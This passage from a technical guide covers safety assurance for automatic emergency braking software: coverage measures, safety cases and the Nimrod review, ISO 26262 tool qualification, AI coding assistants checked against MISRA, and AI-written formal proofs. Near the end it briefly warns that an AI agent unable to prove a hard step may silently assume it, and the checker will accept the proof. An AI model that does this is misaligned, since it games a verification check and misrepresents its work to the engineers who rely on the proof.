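| Results | Release 4.2: all six unit tests passed; longest delay in 10,000 runs was 44 ms |

The requirement supports both goals and inherits its ASIL C rating from SG-1, which is also why it includes the word "confirmed". An engineer who wanted to remove the radar check to speed up the system could follow the link upwards to see which goal that would violate.

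To write the timing test, the team must decide what the 100 ms covers. They might start the clock when the obstacle's new position reaches the braking decision and stop it when the request goes out on the vehicle's network. The clock cannot start when a pedestrian steps out, because the detector alone needs more than 100 ms to confirm a person. A new position may wait up to 20 ms for the next run of the braking decision, which takes 5 ms. The brake command may add a wait of up to 10 ms and 2 ms of work, and the network up to another 10 ms. The worst case is therefore 47 ms if no program has to restart.

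Even a complete trace does not establish that the requirement is good enough. To stop before a stationary obstacle, the car has to start the process at a time to collision of at least

T = d + v / (2a)

where d is the delay before the brakes take hold, v the speed and a the deceleration. Allow 100 ms for the command and 200 ms for brake pressure to build up, and take a deceleration of 9 m/s². At 50 km/h, T is 1.07 seconds. A car that waits until 0.9 seconds will hit the pedestrian at about 24 km/h, although every test of the requirement passes. By the same formula, a threshold of 0.9 seconds is sufficient only up to about 39 km/h.

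A real system would probably brake partially beforehand or raise the threshold with speed. But a reviewer has to find the problem first, by comparing the requirement's content with its goal. A tool that checks for missing links will not detect it, because no links are missing.

### Statement, branch and MC/DC coverage

Once the tests exist, the team measures how much of the code they ran. In Rust, one of the languages proposed for the braking decision, the central lines could be:

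```rust
if confirmed && ttc_ms < 900 && !driver_override {
    request_full_braking();
}
```

The decision has three conditions, each either true or false, so there are eight combinations. The four logic tests in the trace use these:

| Test | Confirmed | Below 0.9 s | No override | Full braking expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| 2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| 3 | yes | no | yes | no |
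| 4 | yes | yes | no | no |

Statement coverage requires the tests to run every statement at least once. Test 1 alone does this, but it would also pass if the engineer had forgotten the conditions and the car braked all the time.

Branch coverage requires every decision to evaluate to true at least once and to false at least once. Tests 1 and 2 achieve this, but code that ignored the driver's override would still pass both.

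Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) also requires the tests to show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Tests 1 and 2 show this for the confirmed obstacle, since they differ only in that condition and have different results. Tests 1 and 3 show it for the threshold, and tests 1 and 4 for the override. If the engineer had left out any one condition, one of the four tests would fail.

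As LDRA explains, MC/DC needs at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination needs 2ⁿ. Three conditions need at least 4 tests instead of 8, and ten need at least 11 instead of 1,024.

In this example, four tests can stand in for eight if the code joins the conditions only with "and" and "or", because making another condition false then can't turn a "no" into a "yes". Tests 2, 3 and 4 each returned "no" with a single false condition. The four untested combinations each have at least two false conditions, so they must also return "no".

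This reasoning fails for some unusual logic errors. Code that brakes whenever an odd number of the conditions are true would pass all four tests with full MC/DC, but it would wrongly brake for a confirmed obstacle far ahead while the driver was overriding. Nobody is likely to write that deliberately, but with only three conditions the team can run all eight possible tests. LDRA considers exhaustive testing practical for up to three conditions.

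ISO 26262 strongly recommends MC/DC only for ASIL D. For the braking decision, which is rated ASIL C, it strongly recommends branch coverage but only recommends MC/DC. Aviation rules are stricter for the most critical level of software, where DO-178B, the predecessor of today's aviation software standard, required MC/DC, according to a NASA tutorial (Hayhurst, 2001).

The tutorial also objects to the phrase "MC/DC testing", because coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. Engineers should write tests from the requirements, run them and then look at which code the tests missed. The missed code is often the most useful result. Time to collision, for example, is calculated by dividing by the closing speed, which is zero when both cars travel equally fast. A careful programmer adds a branch for that case, but the braking requirement does not mention it, so nobody has written a test for it.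 Hayhurst calls for documenting such additions as derived requirements and testing them. If engineers forget, the coverage report will show a branch that no test entered.

Ansys lists four explanations for such a gap: incomplete tests, an inadequate requirement, a requirement that nobody wrote down, or code that does something nobody intended. If the tests are incomplete, the team needs to add another. Otherwise, it has to correct the requirements or the code, and a test written only to raise the percentage would hide the problem.

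### What full coverage leaves unproved

Coverage shows that the tests ran the code, but not that they would have caught a mistake in it. Suppose test 1 uses a time to collision of 500 ms and test 3 uses 2,000 ms. If the programmer had typed a threshold of 1,500 instead of 900, all four logic tests would still pass and MC/DC would still be 100 per cent. The tests at 899 and 900 ms are included to catch a wrong threshold. The test at 900 ms also fails if the programmer wrote "at or below" instead of "below".

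The faulty closing-speed subtraction in C is another example. Any single test runs that line and so covers it completely. If the car ahead is slower in every test, the result is always correct, and the coverage report does not show that the subtraction fails when the car ahead is faster.

Coverage also cannot detect missing code. If the team never thought about a frozen radar that keeps repeating its last distance, the code has no branch for this case and the coverage report shows no gap. Coverage also doesn't establish that the software meets the 100 ms limit. Ansys points out that engineers cannot prove by measurement that they have seen the worst-case execution time, so the team needs the 47 ms calculation to support the 44 ms measured in 10,000 runs. Code coverage is very weak evidence for the object detector, because a single image can run nearly all of a neural network's code.

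### From a pile of records to a safety case

An assessor who receives every work product for release 4.2 still has to work out why, together, they show that the car is safe. A safety case is meant to explain this. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)*, which guides Britain's armed forces, defines it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into three elements: a claim, which is a statement that is either true or false; evidence, which establishes facts; and an argument, which explains why those facts support the claim.

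Test reports and traces contain plenty of evidence, but they usually leave out the reasoning. Kelly (2011) writes in *Safety Cases* that problems arise because arguments are implicit, evidence is scattered and varied, and developers know more about their product than regulators do.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) is a way of drawing the argument as a diagram. Goals are claims, strategies explain how a goal breaks down into smaller ones, and solutions point to evidence. The diagram also records context and assumptions. A small argument for the braking decision could read as follows:

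- Goal 1: Release 4.2 commands full braking when it should, and only then.
  - Context: the example car, with a driver who remains responsible; safety goals SG-1 and SG-2.
  - Strategy: argue separately about logic, timing, inputs and the threshold.
    - Goal 2: The decision is correct for every combination of its three conditions.
      - Solution: results of all eight logic tests and the coverage report.
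    - Goal 3: The command goes out within 100 ms.
      - Solution: the 47 ms calculation and 10,000 measurements.
    - Goal 4: The software confirms an obstacle only if one is there.
      - Assumption: nothing deceives the camera and the radar at the same time.
      - Solution: road recordings and tests with deliberately false sensor data.
    - Goal 5: A threshold of 0.9 s leaves enough room to stop.
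      - Undeveloped: no evidence yet.

In GSN, a small diamond under a box marks an undeveloped goal. Here it marks the problem that the trace could not reveal. An engineer who looks for evidence for Goal 5 has to do the stopping calculation and will find that the goal is false above 39 km/h. The assumption under Goal 4 is also open to challenge. A steel bridge reflects radar and casts a dark shadow on the road, so it could conceivably cause errors in both sensors.

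Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2026), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, find that engineers in the car industry often "wrap up" the safety argument at the end, after design and testing. They recommend developing it together with the system, in the three stages that Kelly proposed. The team writes a preliminary version after reviewing the requirements, an interim version after the initial design and early validation, and an operational version with complete evidence before the product enters service. If the team found the problem with Goal 5 while writing the preliminary version, it would only have to change a number in the requirement, but just before launch it would also have to repeat the tests for false braking, because a car that brakes earlier will also brake more often without need.

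### What UL 4600 adds

ISO 26262 requires a safety case too, but the safety case plays a much larger role in UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products first published in 2020. Its principal author was Koopman, who testified in the Toyota trial. The standard covers products that operate without human supervision, so it doesn't apply to an ordinary AEB system, where the driver remains responsible.

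In a comparison by Hobbs and others, cited by Loba and colleagues, ISO 26262 can be read as having teams finish the safety argument shortly before deployment, and UL 4600 as having them base the product's development on it. Loba and colleagues add that ISO 26262 does allow teams to return to earlier work, so the difference depends partly on how companies use the standard.

UL 4600 gives long lists of topics that the argument has to address, and a developer who considers one irrelevant must justify leaving it out. It does not prescribe design methods or set a pass mark for driving. It also calls for independent assessment and for safety performance indicators, which are measurements taken in service that can show a claim was wrong. For Goal 4, a suitable indicator would be the number of full-braking events in which the stored images show an empty road.

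A driverless car needs a safety argument more than automatic emergency braking (AEB) does, because nobody inside can correct its mistakes and no list of required documents covers every situation it may meet. Loba and colleagues argue that, for automated driving, collecting the work products that standards require is no longer enough. They note that international rules already require a safety argument for the type approval of automated vehicles. An AEB team can use the same approach, though it isn't required to.

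### Four ways in which documents mislead

Documents written after the fact describe what the code does instead of what it should do. The version history often shows which documents were written late. If the unit design for the braking decision dates from three weeks before the audit and the code from two years earlier, nobody used that design to write the code. A late document may also repeat the program line by line and mention no rejected alternatives. With old software, the team may have to write some documents late. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017) endorses advice from the University of York that, even for old software, it is counterproductive to reconstruct the safety case that should have existed originally. The team should instead look for today's hazards and for controls that do not work well enough.

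Links can also exist without being meaningful. UL Solutions' *Automotive SPICE Pocket Guide* (2024), on a scheme for assessing how car suppliers develop software, defines traceability as the existence of meaningful links and treats it separately from consistency. If someone links SSR-031 to a test that only checks that the software starts without crashing, the tool will still count the requirement as tested. Mäder observes in *Strategic traceability for safety-critical projects* that engineers often document the core of a design in several models, each with a single viewpoint. This is part of the problem, because the person who adds a link may understand only one end of it.

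An assessor can check a link by deliberately breaking the code. If the assessor deletes the override condition and every test linked to SSR-031 still passes, the link is worthless as evidence. A small random sample of links can be enough to find a problem. If one link in ten would fail this check, a sample of 20 has an 88 per cent chance of including at least one such link (1 − 0.9²⁰).

Tests copied from the code are harder to recognise, because they look thorough. An engineer might run the C version of the closing-speed function with speeds of 20 and 25, get 65,531 and enter this as the expected result. The test passes and the coverage is complete, but the test will fail as soon as someone corrects the subtraction. Typical signs are a long series of tests that have never failed and expected values that nobody can derive from a requirement. Asking the engineer to work out one expected value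 by hand usually shows whether the tests were copied from the code.

Finally, a team may build its argument to confirm a conclusion it has already reached. Loba and colleagues cite a warning that this happens easily when engineers gather evidence before formulating the argument, because they then fit the argument to the evidence they have. The best-documented example comes from military aviation.

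### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in flight, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave investigated the wider causes and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling, entered a bay in the fuselage and met a hot-air duct. The danger had been in the design for years, and according to the Military Aviation Authority, it is at least as likely as not that no part of the aircraft had failed.

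The Nimrod had a safety case that should have revealed this. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, carried out the first two phases and a team at the Ministry of Defence the third, between 2001 and 2005. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the review quoted in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The Military Aviation Authority compares several of its statements with the real aircraft:

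| The safety case said | On the aircraft |
|---|---|
| A system detected and suppressed fires in the bay | The bay had neither |
| The hot-air duct was in use only during engine start | Crews routinely used it throughout the flight |
| Insulation lowered the duct's surface temperature | The insulation had gaps, and some of it was in poor condition |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | By 2006 there was about one leak a fortnight |

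The last row shows how little anyone had checked the document against experience. If the figure applied to the aircraft as a whole, 26 leaks a year would require 26 million flying hours a year, or about 3,000 Nimrods flying nonstop.

The review's executive summary, reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes how these errors survived. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open" and 30 per cent "unclassified", but gave its customer the impression that the work was complete. The fire hazard from the duct was both open and unclassified. The ministry's team, which had not read the reports carefully, later rated it "tolerable". QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports. Haddon-Cave traced much of this to a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years.

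An AEB team could repeat the mistake in the fire-suppression claim. Its safety case might state that the brake controller rejects outdated requests only because the previous model's controller did. An assessor should choose a few such protections and ask to see them work in the current car. The equivalent of "safe anyway" would be to say that the last model ran for five years without complaints, which proves little about rare faults, as the arithmetic of service records shows.

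The engineers and crews who used the aircraft at its base, RAF Kinloss, did not help write the safety case, and few knew it existed. They could have corrected the statement about the duct at once. The comparable people for emergency braking are test drivers, workshop staff and the engineers who handle customer complaints about false braking.

In his 2017 speech, Haddon-Cave also warned that a GSN diagram can become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the goal at the top states that the system is safe. He had seen some diagrams that were yards long. He recommended replacing the name "safety case" with "risk case" to remind people that they are managing risks, not assuming safety. A team that keeps the old name can get much of the benefit by writing next to each goal what finding would prove it false.

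### Paperwork and engineering time

Many engineers think time spent on documentation would be better spent making the product safer, and the Nimrod is strong evidence for their view. Haddon-Cave described a culture of "paper safety" in which consultants produced long documents partly to justify their invoices. Such documents can be worse than none. The Military Aviation Authority notes that the false claim about fire suppression could discourage anyone from thinking further about the hazard.

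Nobody can review or maintain reasoning that exists only in someone's head. Suppose a new engineer wants to raise the braking threshold from 0.9 to 1.1 seconds to protect a pedestrian when the car is travelling at 50 km/h. The old value may have been a guess, or the result of months of work on false braking at motorway speeds. If the engineer who chose it has left without recording why, the new engineer must repeat the work or risk undoing it.

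The reply is the stronger argument, and the Nimrod example also supports it. The claim about fire suppression was written down, so any mechanic who knew the bay could have quickly refuted it. It went uncorrected because nobody with that knowledge read it. But the critics are right about length, since fewer people read longer documents. At three minutes a page, a 3,000-page safety case takes 150 hours to read, or about four working weeks, and few managers will give a reviewer that much time.

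Lord Cullen, who led the inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, said that a safety case need not contain every detail of each risk assessment, provided that it states the methods and where to find the details (quoted by Haddon-Cave). For the example stack, that could mean an argument of perhaps 20 pages, with links to the test results and analyses. Haddon-Cave called safety cases invaluable, but he also wanted them to be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

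The Military Aviation Authority points out that a safety case reduces risk only if people act on what they find. An assessor can ask the AEB team when it last changed the software because of something it discovered while writing the argument. If the team has worked on the case for two years and cannot name one change, either the system's design was unusually good or the team wrote the case to satisfy the auditor.

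## Trusting the tools: compilers, checkers and AI coding assistants

Most of the evidence an assessor sees about the braking code comes through software tools. The compiler turns source code into the program that runs in the car, the static analyser produces the MISRA report, and the test runner reports that six unit tests passed. All three tools have faults of their own, so ISO 26262 requires the team to decide how much evidence it needs for each tool before relying on that tool's output. The same method works for AI coding assistants, which barely existed when ISO published the current edition in 2018.

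### How ISO 26262 rates a tool

Under Part 8 of the standard, the team documents the tool's version and settings, its inputs and outputs, and what the team does with the result. The team then rates that use of the tool on two scales.

Tool impact (TI) rates whether a fault in the tool could put an error into safety-related software or let an existing error go unnoticed. The rating is TI1 if the team can argue that neither could happen, and TI2 otherwise. A program for booking meeting rooms is TI1, but nearly every tool that handles code, requirements or test results is TI2.

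Tool error detection (TD) describes how likely the team is to prevent or notice such an error by other means. TD1 stands for high confidence, TD2 for medium confidence and TD3 for anything less. The two ratings together give the tool confidence level (TCL):

| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

A tool at TCL1 needs no qualification. At TCL2 or TCL3, the team has to qualify the tool by collecting evidence that it is fit for this use. TCL3 means that a tool needs a lot of evidence, not that it deserves a lot of confidence. The level depends on how the tool is used, so the same compiler can be TCL2 in one project and TCL3 in the next.

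### Rating a compiler, a static analyser and a test runner

A compiler fault could drop the check on the driver's override from the braking decision, so the compiler is TI2. Such faults are a particular risk in optimised code, where the compiler removes and reorders instructions to make the program faster. If the team runs its unit tests on a desktop computer with optimisation off, then builds the release for the car's processor with optimisation on, it has tested a different program from the one in the car, and the appropriate rating is TD3. Repeating every test on the car's processor with the release build supports TD2, because the test for the driver's override will fail if the check is missing. TD1 would be hard to defend, because the tests try only a few inputs and a compiler error might affect others.

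A static analyser is also TI2 because it can miss a violation, even though it cannot damage the code. False alarms waste time but don't make the car less safe. The analyser's TD rating depends on how likely other checks are to catch what it misses. If reviewers stop checking for unset variables because the analyser does it, and the tests seldom reveal them, the rating is TD3. A second analyser from another supplier could bring it to TD2.

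A test runner can report a pass for a test that never ran. This is easy to detect. The team can add a deliberately failing test to every batch and compare the number of tests that ran with the number in the verification specification. Coverage figures from a separate tool also help, since a test that never ran covers no code. With all three checks in place, TD1 is reasonable.

| Tool | Possible error | Other ways to notice it | Rating |
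|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler | Changes or drops an instruction | All tests repeated on the release build | TI2, TD2: TCL2 |
| Static analyser | Misses a violation | Few, because reviewers rely on it | TI2, TD3: TCL3 |
| Test runner | Reports a pass for a test that did not run | Planted failure, test count, coverage | TI2, TD1: TCL1 |

ISO 26262 offers four ways to qualify a tool. The team can show that the same version has a good record in comparable use, with every malfunction written down. It can evaluate the supplier's process for developing the tool. It can validate the tool by testing it against its requirements and studying how it fails. Or it can use a tool developed to a safety standard. No safety standard fits tools completely, so in practice the supplier follows a selection of requirements from one.

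For a TCL2 tool used on ASIL C software, the standard strongly recommends relying on the tool's service record or evaluating its development process. For a TCL3 tool, it strongly recommends validating the tool or developing it to a safety standard, which usually costs far more. A team that repeats its tests on the release build can therefore avoid much of the work of qualifying the compiler.

Like test driving, validation can easily miss a rare error, and its test programs must resemble the code in the car.

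### What a qualified compiler promises

Ferrocene is a version of the Rust compiler that the German company Ferrous Systems maintains for safety-critical work. TÜV SÜD first qualified it in 2023, for ISO 26262 projects up to ASIL D. A team that writes its braking-decision code in Rust can buy the qualification evidence instead of producing it, but still has to confirm that it uses the compiler in the way TÜV SÜD examined.

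The qualification applies only to a particular release, to certain processors and to the compiler options that the safety manual allows. An engineer who switches to a newer release loses the qualification. A qualified compiler can still have faults, so the team has to check whether any of the known problems that Ferrous Systems publishes affect its own code.

The customer gets good reason to believe that the compiler translates programs correctly, but a correct compiler also preserves errors in the source code. If the team leaves Rust's overflow checks off, even a flawless compiler will translate the faulty closing-speed subtraction as written.

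Unlike the compiler, any library code used in the braking decision runs in the car, so the team has to justify it as a software component with an ASIL. Qualifying the compiler provides no evidence that the thousands of free Rust packages it can compile are safe.

### Applying the method to an AI coding assistant

An AI coding assistant uses a large language model (LLM), a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and code. An engineer describes a function in words and the assistant writes the code. Many assistants also work as agents, which edit files, run tests and try to fix their own mistakes. An assistant that writes braking code can introduce an error into it, so its tool impact is TI2.

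None of the four qualification methods suits an AI coding assistant. A record of past use counts only for the same version in comparable use, and suppliers replace hosted models every few months. Validation is difficult because the assistant may write different functions for the same request, and a small change in wording can also change the result. The team usually cannot examine how the supplier trained the model, and suppliers do not develop general-purpose models to a functional-safety standard.

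A team could run a downloadable model on its own computers, fix the version and turn off the randomness in its answers. The team would then at least be validating a tool that doesn't change. But good answers to a thousand test requests would still be weak evidence that the model will answer the next one well, because that request is likely to describe a function nobody has asked for before.

The usual route is to leave the assistant unqualified and check everything it writes. If the team has high confidence that its reviews, analysis and tests would catch the assistant's errors, the tool error detection rating is TD1 and the resulting tool confidence level is TCL1. An assessor should ask what that confidence is based on. A team could plant 30 realistic faults in generated functions and see how many its normal checks find. If they find all 30, the team can be 95 per cent confident that the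 checks miss fewer than about one such fault in ten. This is better evidence than an unsupported assertion, though it may not be enough for ASIL C.

Confidence in code that passes its tests is misplaced if the AI assistant that wrote the code also wrote the tests. Suppose the assistant misreads a braking requirement and lets the driver's override work only before braking has begun. Tests based on the same misreading will pass. Suppose also that 2 per cent of generated functions contain a dangerous mistake. Independent checks that catch 90 per cent of these mistakes leave two bad functions in every thousand. If the checks are based on the assistant's misunderstandings and catch only 40 per cent, they leave twelve.

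Full checking also limits how much time an assistant can save. If the assistant writes 2,000 lines in an afternoon and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, the review takes ten hours. If a team reports a large gain in speed with no increase in review time, its reviewers have probably stopped reading the code closely.

### MISRA's position on AI-generated code

Carmakers generated code automatically long before LLMs. An engineer draws a control system as a diagram in a modelling language such as Simulink, and a code generator translates the diagram into C. In the introduction to its guidelines for such code, MISRA (2025) compares this translation to compilation. The generator can still produce C with undefined behaviour, so MISRA considers that similar criteria apply to generated and handwritten code. But ISO 26262 lets the team do its unit and integration testing on the diagram if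 it also runs the same test cases on both the diagram and the generated code and compares the results.

MISRA also relaxes some guidelines for code that, in the wording Flaherty reports, is "never read or modified by a human". The ban on names that differ only in similar-looking characters, such as the letter l and the digit 1, serves no purpose if nobody reads the code.

According to Rozenau (2025), in *How MISRA C 2025 Is Tackling AI & Rust Challenges*, MISRA holds LLM-generated code to the same standard as human-written code because LLMs lack the deterministic guarantees of model-based generators. Rozenau says the code therefore needs static analysis, peer review and unit tests. Rozenau writes for Parasoft, which sells a MISRA checker, so this is a supplier's account of the committee's view.

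This position is sensible because neither reason for leniency applies here. A request in English cannot run, so the team has nothing to compare the generated code with. The team's safety argument also depends on people reading the code, so confusing names are as harmful as in any other code.

Parasoft also connects its checker to GitHub Copilot so that the AI assistant can propose repairs for MISRA violations. Fixing many violations at once then takes much less work, but it is no safer if the repairs are often wrong.

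### Testing language models against MISRA rules

Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026), in *Generation and Verification*, cite a 2025 comparison in which no popular chatbot wrote code that complied with MISRA C++. The request was for checksum programs, and it explicitly demanded full compliance. A commercial checker then applied the 2008 edition of the rules:

| Chatbot | Lines of code | Violations | Did it compile? |
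|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60 | 13 | No |
| ChatGPT (GPT-4o) | 69 | 18 | Yes |
| Microsoft Copilot | 68 | 25 | Yes, with warnings |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 65 | 32 | Yes |
| Meta AI | 52 | 67 | Yes, with warnings |

The ranking means little. The code with the fewest violations did not compile, and 12 of GPT-4o's 18 violations came from one line of test data. Only one of GPT-4o's violations of required rules was in the checksum calculations themselves, and it corrected that violation when asked. Each chatbot had only one attempt, and a second might have scored quite differently.

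*Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%* describes a more careful experiment. It covered 26 C++ tasks and four models, with 20 runs per condition, and used the complete MISRA C++:2023 rules. The researchers condensed the long rule texts and reduced violations by 83%. At that rate, a program that began with 12 violations would still have about two, so the team would still need the checker.

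Checking can also be part of code generation. Zinovyeva and colleagues cite an experiment with industrial control programs in which extra training and repeated verification raised the success rate from 47 to 72 per cent. They also cite research showing that models gain only modestly from repairing their own code because they evaluate it poorly, and that they have trouble correcting themselves without outside feedback. A compiler or static analyser can provide that feedback.

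### The AUMOVIO study

The comparison in *Generation and Verification* itself, from October 2026, is closer to the example stack because it used production car software. Zinovyeva and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the car-parts supplier AUMOVIO collected more than 6,000 functions from AUMOVIO's C and C++ projects. They also collected what an engineer would consult when writing each function: its inputs and outputs, its documentation, the linked requirements and, where available, a diagram of the intended behaviour. They held back 822 functions, 574 in C and 248 in C++, and had language models write their own versions from this material. AUMOVIO's engineers had written the originals before the company introduced the assistant.

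The researchers used Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Amazon's Nova Pro. Claude Sonnet 4, Nova Pro and one variant of Qwen3-32B relied on instructions and rules in the prompt alone. The researchers fine-tuned two other variants of Qwen3-32B, training them further on AUMOVIO's code. For one of these, they first removed near-duplicate functions from the code. All three models date from 2024 or 2025 and were no longer the newest when the study appeared, so the scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

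To score the code, the researchers wrote checkers using regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text. The checkers covered 57 coding rules for C and 107 for C++, such as checking a pointer before using it. They also covered 37 architecture rules for C and 30 for C++, such as keeping software layers separate. A text search cannot follow a value through a program, so the researchers left out every rule that requires this. They describe the results as conformance to patterns, not compliance with MISRA.

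The table gives the average number of violations per function:

| Author of the code | Coding, C | Architecture, C | Coding, C++ | Architecture, C++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, prompt only | 1.22 | 0.54 | 1.73 | 0.10 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned | 1.31 | 0.84 | 1.81 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B, fine-tuned without near-duplicates | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.25 | 0.02 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 2.61 | 0.12 |
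| Nova Pro | 1.63 | 1.48 | 2.88 | 0.24 |
| AUMOVIO's engineers | 2.45 | 2.20 | 0.84 | 0.06 |

In C, every model scored better than the engineers whose code runs in vehicles on the road, and the best variant had half as many coding violations. In C++, the engineers' code had the fewest violations, though one Qwen variant scored slightly better on architecture.

Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute the C result to a flaw in the measure. The generated functions were full of defensive code, such as checks for null pointers, and the checkers counted each missing check as a violation. Engineers often leave out a check because another part of the program already guarantees the condition, which a text search of one function cannot detect.

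An invented example from the braking software shows how misleading the score can be. Suppose a function returns the distance to an obstacle, and the code that calls it has already confirmed that the obstacle exists. An engineer might write just one line:

```c
return obstacle->distance_m;
```

An assistant might write this:

```c
uint16_t distance_m = 0U;
if (obstacle != NULL)
{
    distance_m = obstacle->distance_m;
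}
return distance_m;
```

The longer version would score better because it has the pointer check, an initial value and a single exit. If a fault elsewhere ever passes an empty pointer, the engineer's version would probably crash, and a watchdog could then switch AEB off. That isn't ideal, but the longer version would instead report an obstacle at zero metres, which would register as a collision in progress and could make the car brake on a clear motorway.

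Unnecessary checks have drawbacks even when they are harmless. Zinovyeva and colleagues point out that the extra branches take up memory and complicate timing analysis. If a pointer is never null in practice, the team also needs an artificial test to cover the branch that handles a null pointer.

The C++ result also calls for some caution. The researchers took the rules from patterns that AUMOVIO already applied, which gave its engineers an advantage. Nobody compiled the generated functions, ran them or compared them with their requirements, so the study cannot show whose code would be safer in a car, in either language. The researchers still consider such checkers useful as a quick filter before an engineer submits code, but recommend established analysis tools for production.

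In the second part of the study, nine AUMOVIO developers tried the assistant on their own projects for two weeks. The assistant offered separate tools for generating functions, editing them and verifying code against the rules. Either the assistant or a developer could start the verification tool, and developers could run it on any code they chose.

The paper presents verification as the most-used tool, but it led by only one vote, with four of ten selections against three for each of the other two. More interestingly, some developers also ran it on code they had written themselves, which an assistant that only generates code could not have helped with. Four of the nine developers used the assistant daily and four rarely. The developers rated its effect on productivity at 4.67 on a seven-point scale, slightly above the midpoint.

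The developers had limited trust in the generated code. One said it always conformed to the rules, and five said it did most of the time. Six of the eight who answered preferred the models without fine-tuning. Speed may explain this, because the hosted models answered in about 15 to 29 seconds and the fine-tuned ones took 85 to 94. These results come from a survey of volunteers, and the researchers did not record how much generated code the developers kept or how heavily they edited it.

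### What a machine-checked proof adds

A model can satisfy a text search with code that only looks careful, but a mathematical proof is a much harder test. In formal verification, somebody states a property of a program as a theorem and proves it for every permitted input. A program called a proof assistant, such as Rocq, checks every step of the proof by fixed rules.

Testing cannot match this, even for small inputs. An eight-byte input has about 18 billion billion possible values, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more than 580,000 years.

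This arrangement suits AI because nobody has to trust the author of the proof. If a language model makes a false step, Rocq rejects it. Under ISO 26262, the team can claim TD1 for the model that writes the proofs, but it then needs confidence in Rocq instead. Rocq changes far less often than the model, and its results do not depend on how a request is worded.

Formal verification long took too much work to be practical for most software. The proof for seL4, a small operating-system kernel, took 20 person-years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that its model Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. The work took a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026).

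The project started from existing fuzz tests, which feed a library large numbers of random inputs to see whether it crashes. The researchers turned the expected result of each test into a theorem about the compiled program, and Claude wrote the proof. The theorems have clear bounds, which EconoTimes and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) describe:

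| Within the proofs | Outside the proofs |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, each the start of one fuzz test | Other ways of using the same libraries |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A single-threaded program on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and Linux, with fixed memory | Several threads, libraries that load at run time, misbehaving hardware |
| No crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that no assertion checks |

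Within these bounds, the proofs revealed problems that years of fuzzing had missed. OpenNET reports that Claude identified and fixed hundreds of bugs, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files. The proofs for those libraries apply to the repaired versions, so a team using an older copy gets no benefit from them.

The proofs are far too long for anyone to read. OpenNET reports about 180 million lines in total, including about 600,000 for a program of 18,000 processor instructions. A reviewer can skip the proofs but must read the theorem and the model of the processor, because Rocq cannot check whether either describes what the team cares about.

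The faulty closing-speed subtraction shows why. In C it causes no crash or memory error, so the program would still pass a proof of the kind in the table. The team would need a stronger theorem stating that, for all speeds from 0 to 70 metres per second, the result equals the car's own speed minus that of the vehicle ahead. The faulty line has no such proof, so attempting one would expose the fault. But if the engineer who writes the theorem puts the two speeds in the wrong order, the assistant can write code with the same mistake and prove it correct. And even if the code were proved to brake at a time to collision below 0.9 seconds, the car still could not stop in time from 50 km/h.

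*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult work shifts to specifications, models and assumptions. Tolmach and Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification.

*Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) illustrates the problem with models. It describes how AI agents verified xv6, a small teaching operating system, down to the bytes of the compiled kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly language, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines, or 240 for each line of the kernel. The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6 and one in the mathematical model of the processor. A valid theorem about a faulty model can still be wrong about the chip. The proof also assumes fairly strict rules about the order in which one processor core's changes to memory become visible to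 the others. Arm processors, which are common in cars, follow looser rules, so applying the result to them would take more work.

These two projects offer an advantage to a team worried about its compiler, because their theorems concern the compiled program, which would include any translation error. With a proof about source code, the compiler must be qualified separately. In Shlyakhtun, Gryzlov and colleagues (2026), *Agent-Driven Verification of Memory Safety for liblzma Decoder Components with VST*, for example, agents proved 22 theorems about parts of a decompression library, using a formal version of its C source. Humans kept control of the specifications throughout 1,595 working sessions on one central function, and Rocq checked the proofs.

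Their theorems hold only if other code meets the stated conditions, such as passing valid inputs. They also establish partial correctness, meaning the result is right if the function finishes. The team would need separate evidence that the function finishes in time for the braking decision to meet the 100 ms limit.

An AEB team could reasonably start with the closing-speed calculation and the braking decision, because both are short and an engineer can state their requirements precisely. Before accepting an AI-written proof, the team should have Rocq list every assumption the theorem depends on, because an agent that cannot prove a difficult step may assume it instead, and Rocq will still accept the proof.

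### Independent checks, records and a responsible engineer

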